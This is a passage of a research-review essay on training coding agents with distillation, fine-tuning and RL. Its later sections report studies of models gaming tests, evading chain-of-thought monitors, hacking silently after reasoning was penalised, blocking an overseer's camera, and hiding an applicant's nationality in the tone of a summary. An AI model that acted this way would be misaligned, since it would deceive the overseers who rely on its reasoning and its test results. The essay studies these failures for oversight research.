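Distillation did better in two cases. When Liu and colleagues reduced the number of attempts per problem from eight to one, distillation overtook GRPO on mathematics, but not on code. Distillation was also very efficient when the teacher was a copy of the student that had already been through RL. The student matched that copy with a fiftieth of the operations that GRPO had needed. This is of little use to someone who already has the copy, but it helps when combining skills. Training one copy with RL on mathematics and another on code, then distilling both into one student, took 42% fewer operations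 than RL on the mixture, including those used to train the two copies.

It isn't clear why Qwen's result was so different. Its student had first been trained to copy a teacher's solutions, which might have made it easier to teach. But GRPO still did better when Liu and colleagues used students that had been through SFT, including one whose teacher had written its SFT examples. The teams also measured compute differently, one in GPU-hours and the other in arithmetic operations. A developer with a suitable teacher should probably test both methods on a small scale before relying on a tenfold reduction in compute.

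### More from each task, or more tasks

Neither study compares RL with ordinary SFT on a realistic coding task. Du, Cai and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *SWE-Dev*, training one version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with SFT and another with PPO, an RL algorithm older than GRPO, on the same 2,000 tasks. Each task was to add a feature to an existing codebase, and the model received the relevant code and answered in a single response.

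| Training | Easy tasks, one attempt | Hard tasks, one attempt | Easy tasks, any of 3 | Hard tasks, any of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7% | 6.7% | 33.4% | 7.7% |
| SFT, 2,000 tasks | 27.1% | 9.8% | 34.5% | 13.6% |
| Outcome RL, 2,000 tasks | 28.3% | 12.3% | 32.7% | 14.3% |
| SFT, more tasks | 36.9% | 18.9% | not reported | not reported |

With equal numbers of tasks, RL did slightly better than SFT, even on hard tasks where the model had started at 6.7%. But Du and colleagues limited RL to 2,000 of the dataset's 14,000 tasks because of the computing it required. SFT could use more of them, and with the extra data it beat RL by more than six points on the hard tasks. The developers didn't publish the cost of each run, so the gain per dollar is unknown.

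They conclude that RL mainly helps the model succeed on its first attempt and does little for its success over several attempts. That fits the results on easy tasks, where the share solved in three attempts fell slightly, but not those on hard tasks, where it almost doubled.

### Coding agents trained in two stages

Most developers of coding agents use both methods in turn. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest record of what each stage adds. The team started with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a large model but a weak coding agent. It often broke the scaffold's rules, for example by creating and editing a file in one turn when only one command per turn was allowed.

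The team had the model attempt each of 7,249 real tasks ten times, then trained it on the 6,548 attempts that passed, about 9% of the total. Training skipped any step that had caused a formatting error. No stronger model was involved, although the prompt for this stage contained one worked example of an agent fixing a short script. The team then ran RL with ten attempts per task and a penalty for taking too many steps.

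| Stage | SWE-bench Verified, one attempt | Any of 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.4% | 31.0% |
| After SFT on its own successes | 20.5% | 43.0% |
| After RL with 65,000 tokens of context | 35.7% | 54.6% |
| After RL with 131,000 tokens of context | 39.0% | 58.4% |

SFT added 9 points and RL another 18.5, though some of the last 3.3 points may come from testing the final model with more context. SFT was short, with a single pass through the data, and Golubev and colleagues say it was meant to teach the model to follow instructions and formats. RL took most of the compute and ran on 128 GPUs. The team didn't try RL on the original model, so the experiment doesn't show that SFT was necessary. The original model scored 11.4%, so RL would already have had some successes to learn from.

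RL can also discourage an agent from repeating itself, as long as its failed attempts stay in the training data. In attempts that ran out of context, the agent was often stuck in a loop. Developers commonly discard such attempts as noise, but Golubev and colleagues warn that the model then gets no penalty for looping and may do it more.

Rainone, Bakker and Memisevic (2025), in *Replacing thinking with tool usage enables reasoning in small language models*, used both stages on much smaller models. Their agent repairs short Python functions through a simple editor that can add, delete or replace a line, or replace a word. After each edit, the editor runs the tests and shows the result. To make demonstrations without a teacher, the team took correct programs, damaged them in one to five random ways, and recorded the edits that would undo the damage, starting with the last change. This produced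 about 35,000 training examples. RL then used harder bugs from failed programs written by an 8-billion-parameter model.

| Model | Direct answer before training | After SFT and RL with the editor |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.3% | 7.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.9% | 13.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 33.4% | 21.7% |

The two smaller models improved and the largest got worse. The largest, with 8 billion parameters, could already fix a third of the programs by rewriting them, and training replaced that with a line-by-line procedure that suited it less well. It was also the only model the team compressed to save memory, which may have contributed. For the smaller models, some of the gain must come from seeing test results after every edit, which they didn't have when answering directly. Rainone and colleagues don't report a score on these bugs between the two training stages, so we can't tell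 how much RL added.

Rewarding the model for each additional test passed worked worse than rewarding it only when it fixed the whole program. More frequent feedback therefore isn't always better, even for a model with only 1 billion parameters.

RL can also add almost nothing. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade 2 has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them for each token. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes SFT on 125,000 agent trajectories and 389,000 examples of simpler tasks such as locating faulty code. In a preliminary study, this mixture gave 49.9% on SWE-bench Verified. After several rounds of RL on other subjects, the model scored 49.8%. RL on writing patches raised its score to 50.8%, and the final model, after further RL in a full agent scaffold, scored 50.2%.

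A model that passes half the time should be ideal for outcome RL, so something else limited the gain. The last stage of RL took its tasks from two of the collections that had also supplied the demonstrations, so the model may have had little left to learn from them. Yang and colleagues say that the model needs stronger RL for agents. A success rate in the right range therefore does not guarantee that RL will help.

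DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1 show what demonstrations can add to RL. R1-Zero was trained only with RL, while R1 started with a few thousand worked examples and then alternated between RL and SFT. On SWE-bench Verified, R1-Zero scored 43.2% and R1 scored 49.2%. On Aider-Polyglot, which tests code editing in several languages, R1-Zero scored 12.2% and R1 scored 53.3%. R1-Zero was also much worse at following instructions, so it may have failed many of the editing tasks by answering in the wrong format. R1 had more training of several kinds, so its first demonstrations can't account for all of its higher scores.

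### Whether fine-tuning can spoil later RL

Fine-tuning can raise a model's score and still make it a worse starting point for RL. Suppose two models each pass 30% of attempts. The first always solves the same 30% of tasks and always fails the others, while the second has a 30% chance of solving any task. With eight attempts per task, the second model would get a mix of passes and failures on 94% of tasks, and the first would get a mix on none.

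SFT can push a model towards the first pattern. Long training on a narrow set of trajectories makes the model's attempts at a task nearly identical. The model then solves familiar kinds of tasks more reliably but tries fewer approaches to others.

In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues trained hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters on mathematics, first with SFT and then with GRPO. A higher score after SFT did not reliably lead to a higher score after RL. In some cases, a model that SFT had improved scored well below the original model once both had been trained with RL. SFT on only short examples could give a higher score at first than SFT on examples of varied length, but often led to a lower score after RL.

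In Deng and colleagues' mathematics experiment, RL also did worse after SFT than without it, but SFT had already lowered the score, so an ordinary test would have revealed the damage. The damage is harder to spot when SFT raises the score. SFT doesn't have to reduce variety, though. After SFT, Golubev and colleagues' agent solved 43% of tasks in ten attempts, up from 31%, probably because it wasted fewer attempts on invalid commands.

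RL can reduce variety too. Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-1.7*, describe runs at the coding company Cognition in which a strong model stopped exploring and its rewards levelled off within a few hundred steps. They trace part of the problem to very unlikely tokens. Suppose a model is choosing among three tokens with probabilities 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01. It happens to pick the third, and the attempt fails. The update then changes the three raw scores behind these probabilities in proportion to

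+0.70, +0.29, −0.99

The third token becomes less likely, as it should. But the first token's score rises more than the second's, although the attempt contained no evidence about either. Over many such updates, the most likely token displaces its alternatives. Cognition reduces this effect with top-p sampling, which excludes the least likely tokens as the model writes.

Changing how a model samples can also harm training. When a software update switched on two similar filters partway through Golubev and colleagues' training, scores improved at first but got worse after five to ten rounds. The training formula assumed that the model had chosen from all possible tokens, but the filters had excluded some. Training with such filters probably requires a formula that accounts for the excluded tokens.

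### What predicts the gain from RL

Kang and colleagues found two measurements that predicted the result of RL better than the score after SFT did. One was pass@k for large k, the share of problems that the model solved at least once in k attempts. The other was the model's loss on worked solutions that it had not trained on. A model that has memorised its demonstrations will have a high loss on new ones, even if its test score looks good.

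Pass@k should matter because it is an upper limit on the share of tasks from which GRPO can learn. A group of k attempts can be mixed only if at least one of them passes. Golubev and colleagues' agent solved only 31% of tasks at least once in ten attempts, so at most 31% of its groups of ten could be mixed. Its average success rate of 11.4% would have given 70% mixed groups if every task had been equally hard. SFT raised the limit from 31% to 43%. These figures are for benchmark tasks, and a developer would want to measure pass@k on the training tasks too.

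After RL, the agent solved 39.0% of tasks in one attempt, close to the 43.0% it had solved in ten attempts after SFT. The share it solved in ten attempts also rose, to 58.4%, so RL made the agent more consistent at tasks already within its reach and also enabled it to solve new ones. FrogNano's developers also saw a gain over eight attempts, but in Qwen's mathematics result, RL left the 64-attempt score unchanged.

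A model with a high pass@k may have room to improve through RL, but the gain can still be small. Before its RL on software, Nemotron-Cascade 2 solved 49.8% of tasks in one attempt and 64.2% within four. That gap left room for it to become more consistent, but RL on writing patches raised its single-attempt score by only one percentage point.

Developers can measure how much RL could help by running the model several times on every training task before RL begins. Yang and colleagues made 16 attempts per task, removed the tasks that always passed, and discarded 90% of those that always failed. For their second stage, Golubev and colleagues removed tasks that the agent had never solved and those it passed about two thirds of the time, which reduced their collection from 7,249 tasks to 2,028. The same attempts can also supply trajectories for SFT.

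### Strong models still gain

Cognition's results suggest that even the strongest models can still gain substantially from RL. It trained SWE-1.7 from Kimi K2.7 and SWE-2 from Kimi K3, two open models that their Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, had already trained extensively with RL. The figures are Cognition's own, from Pan, Baronio and colleagues and from *Introducing SWE-2* (2026).

| Benchmark | Kimi K2.7 | SWE-1.7 | Kimi K3 | SWE-2 |
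|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 30.1% | 42.3% | 44.2% | 50.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 72.7% | 81.5% | 88.3% | 92.8% |

Cognition also designed FrontierCode and applied similar ideas of good engineering when choosing training tasks for its models, so the benchmark may favour them. On Terminal-Bench, which comes from outside the company, RL reduced the share of tasks that Kimi K3 failed from 11.7% to 7.2%, a large improvement for a model that was already close to the top.

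A model that scores 88% on a benchmark may pass a different share of its training tasks. Cognition filters out tasks that offer little to learn from, and it tripled the number of training environments between the two models. With hard enough tasks, even a very capable model will produce mixed groups. These tasks also need reliable tests, and Cognition had to keep strengthening its own to stop the models from gaming them.

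Strong models also have fewer stronger models to learn from. SWE-2 scored 92.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, higher than any other model Cognition lists, so demonstrations from those models might have added little on that benchmark. On the harder Terminal-Bench 4, RL raised SWE-2's score from 21.5% to 27.3%, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9%. A developer allowed to train on Astra's trajectories might gain more from them than from further RL, even with a 2.8-trillion-parameter student.

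### A worked decision at 0%, 10% and 40%

The following procedure is an inference from these studies, and nobody has tested it. Suppose a developer has a small model, 500 training tasks with working tests, and access to a stronger open model. The developer first runs the small model eight times on every task, for a total of 4,000 attempts.

**At 0%**, none of the 4,000 attempts passes, so the true success rate is probably below about 0.08%. Even at that rate, only around three of the 500 tasks would give a mixed group, and RL would spend nearly all of its budget on attempts that teach the model nothing. The developer should read some of the failed attempts before buying any demonstrations. If most of them contain invalid commands or never submit a patch, a simpler scaffold may help more than any training, as it did for FrogNano's starting model. If the commands work but the model doesn't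 know how to proceed, a few hundred demonstrations are a cheap next step, since SERA's first 400 cost $75. The developer can then repeat the eight attempts per task, preferably on easier tasks too, and buy more demonstrations until some groups are mixed.

**At a 10% pass rate**, about 400 attempts pass, and their spread across tasks matters. If every task has a 10% chance, about 285 of the 500 groups will contain both passes and failures. If the model passes half of its attempts on 100 tasks and none on the rest, only about 99 will. RL could begin in either case, but a short round of SFT is probably the better first step, because it takes few resources and can make many more tasks usable. The stronger model can supply the trajectories, or the developer can use the weaker model's 400 successes, as Golubev and colleagues did with their model's. The developer should compare versions of the fine-tuned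 model by the share of tasks solved at least once in eight attempts as well as by average score. RL should start when another batch of demonstrations no longer raises that share much.

**At 40%**, nearly every group will contain both successes and failures if the successes are evenly spread, so RL is worth trying. FrogNano gained 22 points from about this level, but Nemotron-Cascade 2 gained almost nothing from a slightly higher one, so the trial should be small and use tasks that did not supply the model's demonstrations. Demonstrations from a much stronger teacher are still an alternative. SERA's student went from 39.7% to 46.6% for another $2,427, or about 2.8 points per $1,000. If a pilot run of RL gains less per dollar on tasks held out from training, the developer should keep buying demonstrations. If no stronger teacher is available, RL is worth trying even if it costs more per point.

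## Does process training make a model easier to oversee?

Some researchers prefer process training because they expect a model trained on steps to be easier for people to understand and check. This reason is separate from any effect on success rates or cost.

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun made this argument in April 2022 at Ought, a research organisation building an AI research assistant called Elicit. The process-based systems they favour break a task into steps that a person can understand, each with its own demonstrations or feedback. Developers of outcome-based systems adjust the whole system to improve its final results. To find out whether iron supplements are worth taking, for example, a process-based system would search for studies, check each one for randomisation and bias, discard the weak ones and summarise the rest. People could trust its answer because each step made sense,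 much as programmers trust an algorithm after reasoning through its lines.

Stuhlmüller and Byun give two reasons for training on process rather than outcomes. Some important tasks, such as forecasting a policy's effects over decades, have outcomes that no one can measure in time for training. Where a measure exists, it can't fully separate good results from results that only look good, and a capable enough system trained on it will eventually exploit the difference if that is easier than doing the work. Rewarding the system for sensible steps instead reduces this incentive.

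The first reason is fairly weak for software repair, where a test suite measures the outcome within minutes. But tests don't measure everything a maintainer cares about, as METR's review of AI-written patches showed. Feedback on steps could cover some of what tests miss, such as whether the agent understood the code before changing it.

### Where to spend human effort

A commenter on the post doubted that process-based systems stay easy to understand as they grow. The commenter argued that if a model was trained for a known outcome in a known environment, its failures are often easier to predict than those of an equally capable program with thousands of hand-written lines. It may also be easier to search automatically for inputs that break the model. Since human supervision is limited, the commenter suggested, it might be better used to specify the outcome than to refine a complicated process.

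This argument works well for coding agents. An engineer who spends an hour improving a hidden test improves the reward for every later attempt at that task, but in the same hour could read only a few trajectories of 35 or more steps. The argument is weaker for qualities that nobody knows how to test, which are the ones Ought cares about most.

Another worry is that process-based systems may perform worse than systems trained end to end, and Stuhlmüller and Byun largely concede this. Image recognition and language processing both began with structured systems, and end-to-end training replaced them because it worked much better. Stuhlmüller and Byun expect constant pressure to tune any process-based system for its overall results, after which its parts no longer have a clear meaning of their own. Developers of coding agents face the same pressure. Those who start with demonstrations will usually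 want to add outcome RL once it improves results, and the outcome reward does nothing to preserve the demonstrated steps.

Copying trajectories also provides only part of what Ought asked for. SERA's student learned from steps, but no person checked that each step was sound, and outcome rewards may have shaped the teacher's habits. The safety argument depends on someone having understood and approved the steps, which a large collection of machine-written trajectories doesn't ensure by itself.

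### Passing the tests without doing the task

A coding model can game its tests by weakening them, or by recognising their inputs and returning the expected outputs. FrogNano's measured rate of attempted cheating, 2 to 3%, depends on how well the judges recognised cheating. Anthropic (2025) included impossible coding tasks in its tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, where cheating is easier to identify because no honest solution can pass.

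A model's chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning it writes before it acts or answers, can also reveal cheating. *CoT Monitoring* describes how OpenAI researchers used GPT-4o to watch for reward hacking while they trained a stronger reasoning model in coding environments. The model often wrote out its plan to subvert the task. A monitor that read this reasoning caught the hacking much better than one that saw only the actions and outputs.

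This supports the view that visible steps help oversight. It doesn't show that rewarding steps makes a model more honest. Testing that would require an experiment that changes the training.

### MONA: approval that ignores later reward

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment at Google DeepMind in *MONA*. Their model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, solves a short programming problem in two steps. It first writes ten tests, which another language model scores from 0 to 1 for being valid and correct. It then writes the program and earns a second score for the share of its own tests that the program passes.

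The first score is deliberately weak. It doesn't measure how much of the problem the tests cover, so the model can write correct but trivial tests that almost any program will pass, for instance ones that all expect the same output.

Ordinary RL encourages this because it credits the first step with everything that follows. If rᵢ is the reward for step i, ordinary RL chooses the action at step i to maximise

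rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T

where T is the last step. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, maximises rᵢ alone. To stop the model from becoming short-sighted, rᵢ includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, which the overseer makes without seeing what actually happens.

Suppose varied tests and trivial tests both score 0.9 for correctness, and the program then passes half of the varied tests and all of the trivial ones. Ordinary RL credits the varied tests with 1.4 and the trivial ones with 1.9, so it pushes the model towards trivial tests. MONA credits both with 0.9, so it doesn't push the model towards either.

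The results matched this reasoning across ten runs of each method. With ordinary RL, the model earned high rewards by writing trivial tests, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, it earned less reward but wrote better programs. Models trained with either method tried writing trivial tests at some point, but only ordinary RL reinforced this.

Ordinary RL and MONA used the same scores for the same steps, so ordinary RL also had step-level feedback, but its model still learned to cheat. MONA prevented this by not rewarding the first step for success in the second.

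Gemini 1.5 Flash could already solve most such problems, so to leave room for RL to improve it, Farquhar and colleagues told it that it was a "bad programmer" who should write an incorrect solution. This weakness was artificial, and a model that really lacks the skill might behave differently.

### What MONA costs

MONA gives up some measured reward by design. It also can't teach a model a good strategy whose value the overseer doesn't see in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, whose famous move experts first mistook for a blunder. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think monitoring and correcting the reward are enough.

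MONA could greatly limit what a model learns about software repair. FrogNano learned to check its work in nearly every attempt because outcome RL rewarded its earlier decision to test when the patch passed. Under MONA, it would learn this only if the overseer judged a test run useful before knowing the result. A good overseer probably would, but it might miss less obvious habits that outcome RL would find.

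The overseer's errors also matter. In a simple grid world, the team rewarded an agent for pushing a block into a hole, after which a camera was supposed to end the episode. The agent could earn a second reward by first blocking the camera's view, and it was more likely to do this when trained to look further ahead. But when the team made the overseer's estimates less accurate, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task well. An unreliable step judge, such as Ye and colleagues', could therefore force a developer to restore some of the incentive that MONA removes.

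The approval also has to be independent of real outcomes. In another experiment, Farquhar and colleagues scored each first step by letting a fixed copy of the model finish the task and measuring the result. Cheating returned because the trained model learned to influence the copy. Step scores that a trainer computes by comparing attempts started before and after a step have the same problem, because they also reward whatever improves the result on the final test.

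MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected output. Weakening a test in a real project may also take a single edit, so a developer would need to block it another way.

### Penalising what a model writes

If a monitor can catch cheating by reading a model's reasoning, developers may want to penalise the model for any cheating the monitor finds. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google did this by accident, when a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning.

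According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the model's use of terms related to hacking fell by 61% during training, but features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks it carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the number of hacks rose in line with the telltale features. Then for every 100 hacks at the start, there would be 126 at the end. Silent hacks would rise from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would fall only from 89 to 80. The 61% fall would then mostly reflect a change in vocabulary, and anyone who relied on it to judge the model's behaviour would have been badly misled.

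This was one small run, and no production model came from it. Google compared it with a similar run in which the reasoning was hidden from the penalty. In that second run, the hacking terms stayed about as frequent throughout, which is good evidence that the penalty made them disappear in the first. The published comparison doesn't show whether the penalty also caused the extra hacking, which could have come from ordinary outcome rewards.

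Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, explains why such penalties can backfire. Let v be the reward for breaking a rule, h the expected reward for following it, q the chance that a monitor detects the violation, and f the penalty. Breaking the rule pays when

v − qf > h

Suppose a trick always passes the tests, so v is 1, and the penalty f is also 1. For a model that can solve 60% of tasks honestly, h is 0.6, so cheating earns more reward than honest work only if the monitor misses more than 60% of the cheating. For a weak model that solves 5%, the threshold is 5%. The weak model has more to gain from cheating, but RL can reinforce a trick only after the model stumbles on it.

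Now suppose the monitor catches 90% of the tricks that the model discusses and 20% of those it doesn't. A trick then earns 0.1 on average if the model discusses it and 0.8 if it doesn't, which is more than even the stronger model earns from honest work. Further training then makes the model better at evading the monitor, which is why Baum doubts that better monitors alone can solve the problem.

A developer who wants to penalise steps should choose actions that a program can check, such as an edit to a protected test file. The agent can avoid that penalty only by not making the edit or by finding another trick. Penalising the reasoning itself is riskier, because the agent can reword it and still take the same actions.

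### Why demonstrations are a different case

Google's result doesn't show that copying good steps has the same effect, because SFT has no penalty that the student could avoid by staying silent. If the teacher explains why it is about to edit a file, the student learns to explain such edits too.

The choice of demonstrations can still create a similar problem. Suppose a developer has 1,000 passing trajectories, of which 30 cheat, 20 openly and 10 silently. A filter that checks the reasoning removes the 20 open cases. The student sees fewer examples of cheating, which is an improvement, but all 10 that remain are silent. Demonstrations can also contain unsupported conclusions, as the P2T study found when it removed its checks for leaked answers.

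The source of the demonstrations may also affect how easy a model is to oversee. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) reports that both RL and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. That control could make it easier for the model to leave a plan out of what it writes. Nearly all demonstrations for coding agents are model-generated, so training on them might make later monitoring harder even if every demonstration is honest. But a model that can control its reasoning may not do so, and the paper calls control an imperfect proxy for how well a monitor would perform.

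It is unclear how much control current models have over their chains of thought. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026) found little such control across leading reasoning models. In October, Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, pointed to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro as an exception with very strong control, which had gone unnoticed because the test for it did not exist when the model came out.

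A direct test of demonstrations would be to fine-tune one student on complete trajectories and another on the same trajectories without the reasoning, then give both the same outcome RL. Comparing how often each student cheats, and how often it does so without disclosing it, would show whether copied reasoning stays informative once the model has an incentive to hide something.

### Orderly steps that do not guide the work

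A student model can learn to write a clear diagnosis, plan and check but may choose its patch for other reasons. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested this by giving models a hint to the answer and checking whether their reasoning acknowledged it. The models often used the hint without mentioning it. Training on steps can even widen the gap between written reasoning and answers. In Palandye and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, step rewards led to more right answers but fewer logically valid solutions than answer rewards did.

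Farquhar and colleagues show that an orderly process can be misleading. In a second experiment, their model reviewed invented loan applications, designed so that the applicant's nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. The model first had to rewrite each application without the nationality, while a monitor penalised any mention of it, and then decide from the rewritten text alone.

With ordinary RL, the model quickly stopped triggering the monitor, but it still made better decisions than it could have without knowing the applicant's nationality. It had learned to hide this information in the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh applicant with almost no money left after expenses favourably, and an English applicant with identical finances doubtfully. To a reader, either summary would have looked like a sensible list of income, job and education.

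The team exposed this by changing only the nationality, which changed the decisions. With MONA, the same edit didn't affect the decisions. A developer could test a coding agent similarly by replacing its diagnosis with a wrong one partway through an attempt and letting the agent continue. If it writes the same patch without first noticing and correcting the error, its original diagnosis probably wasn't guiding the repair.
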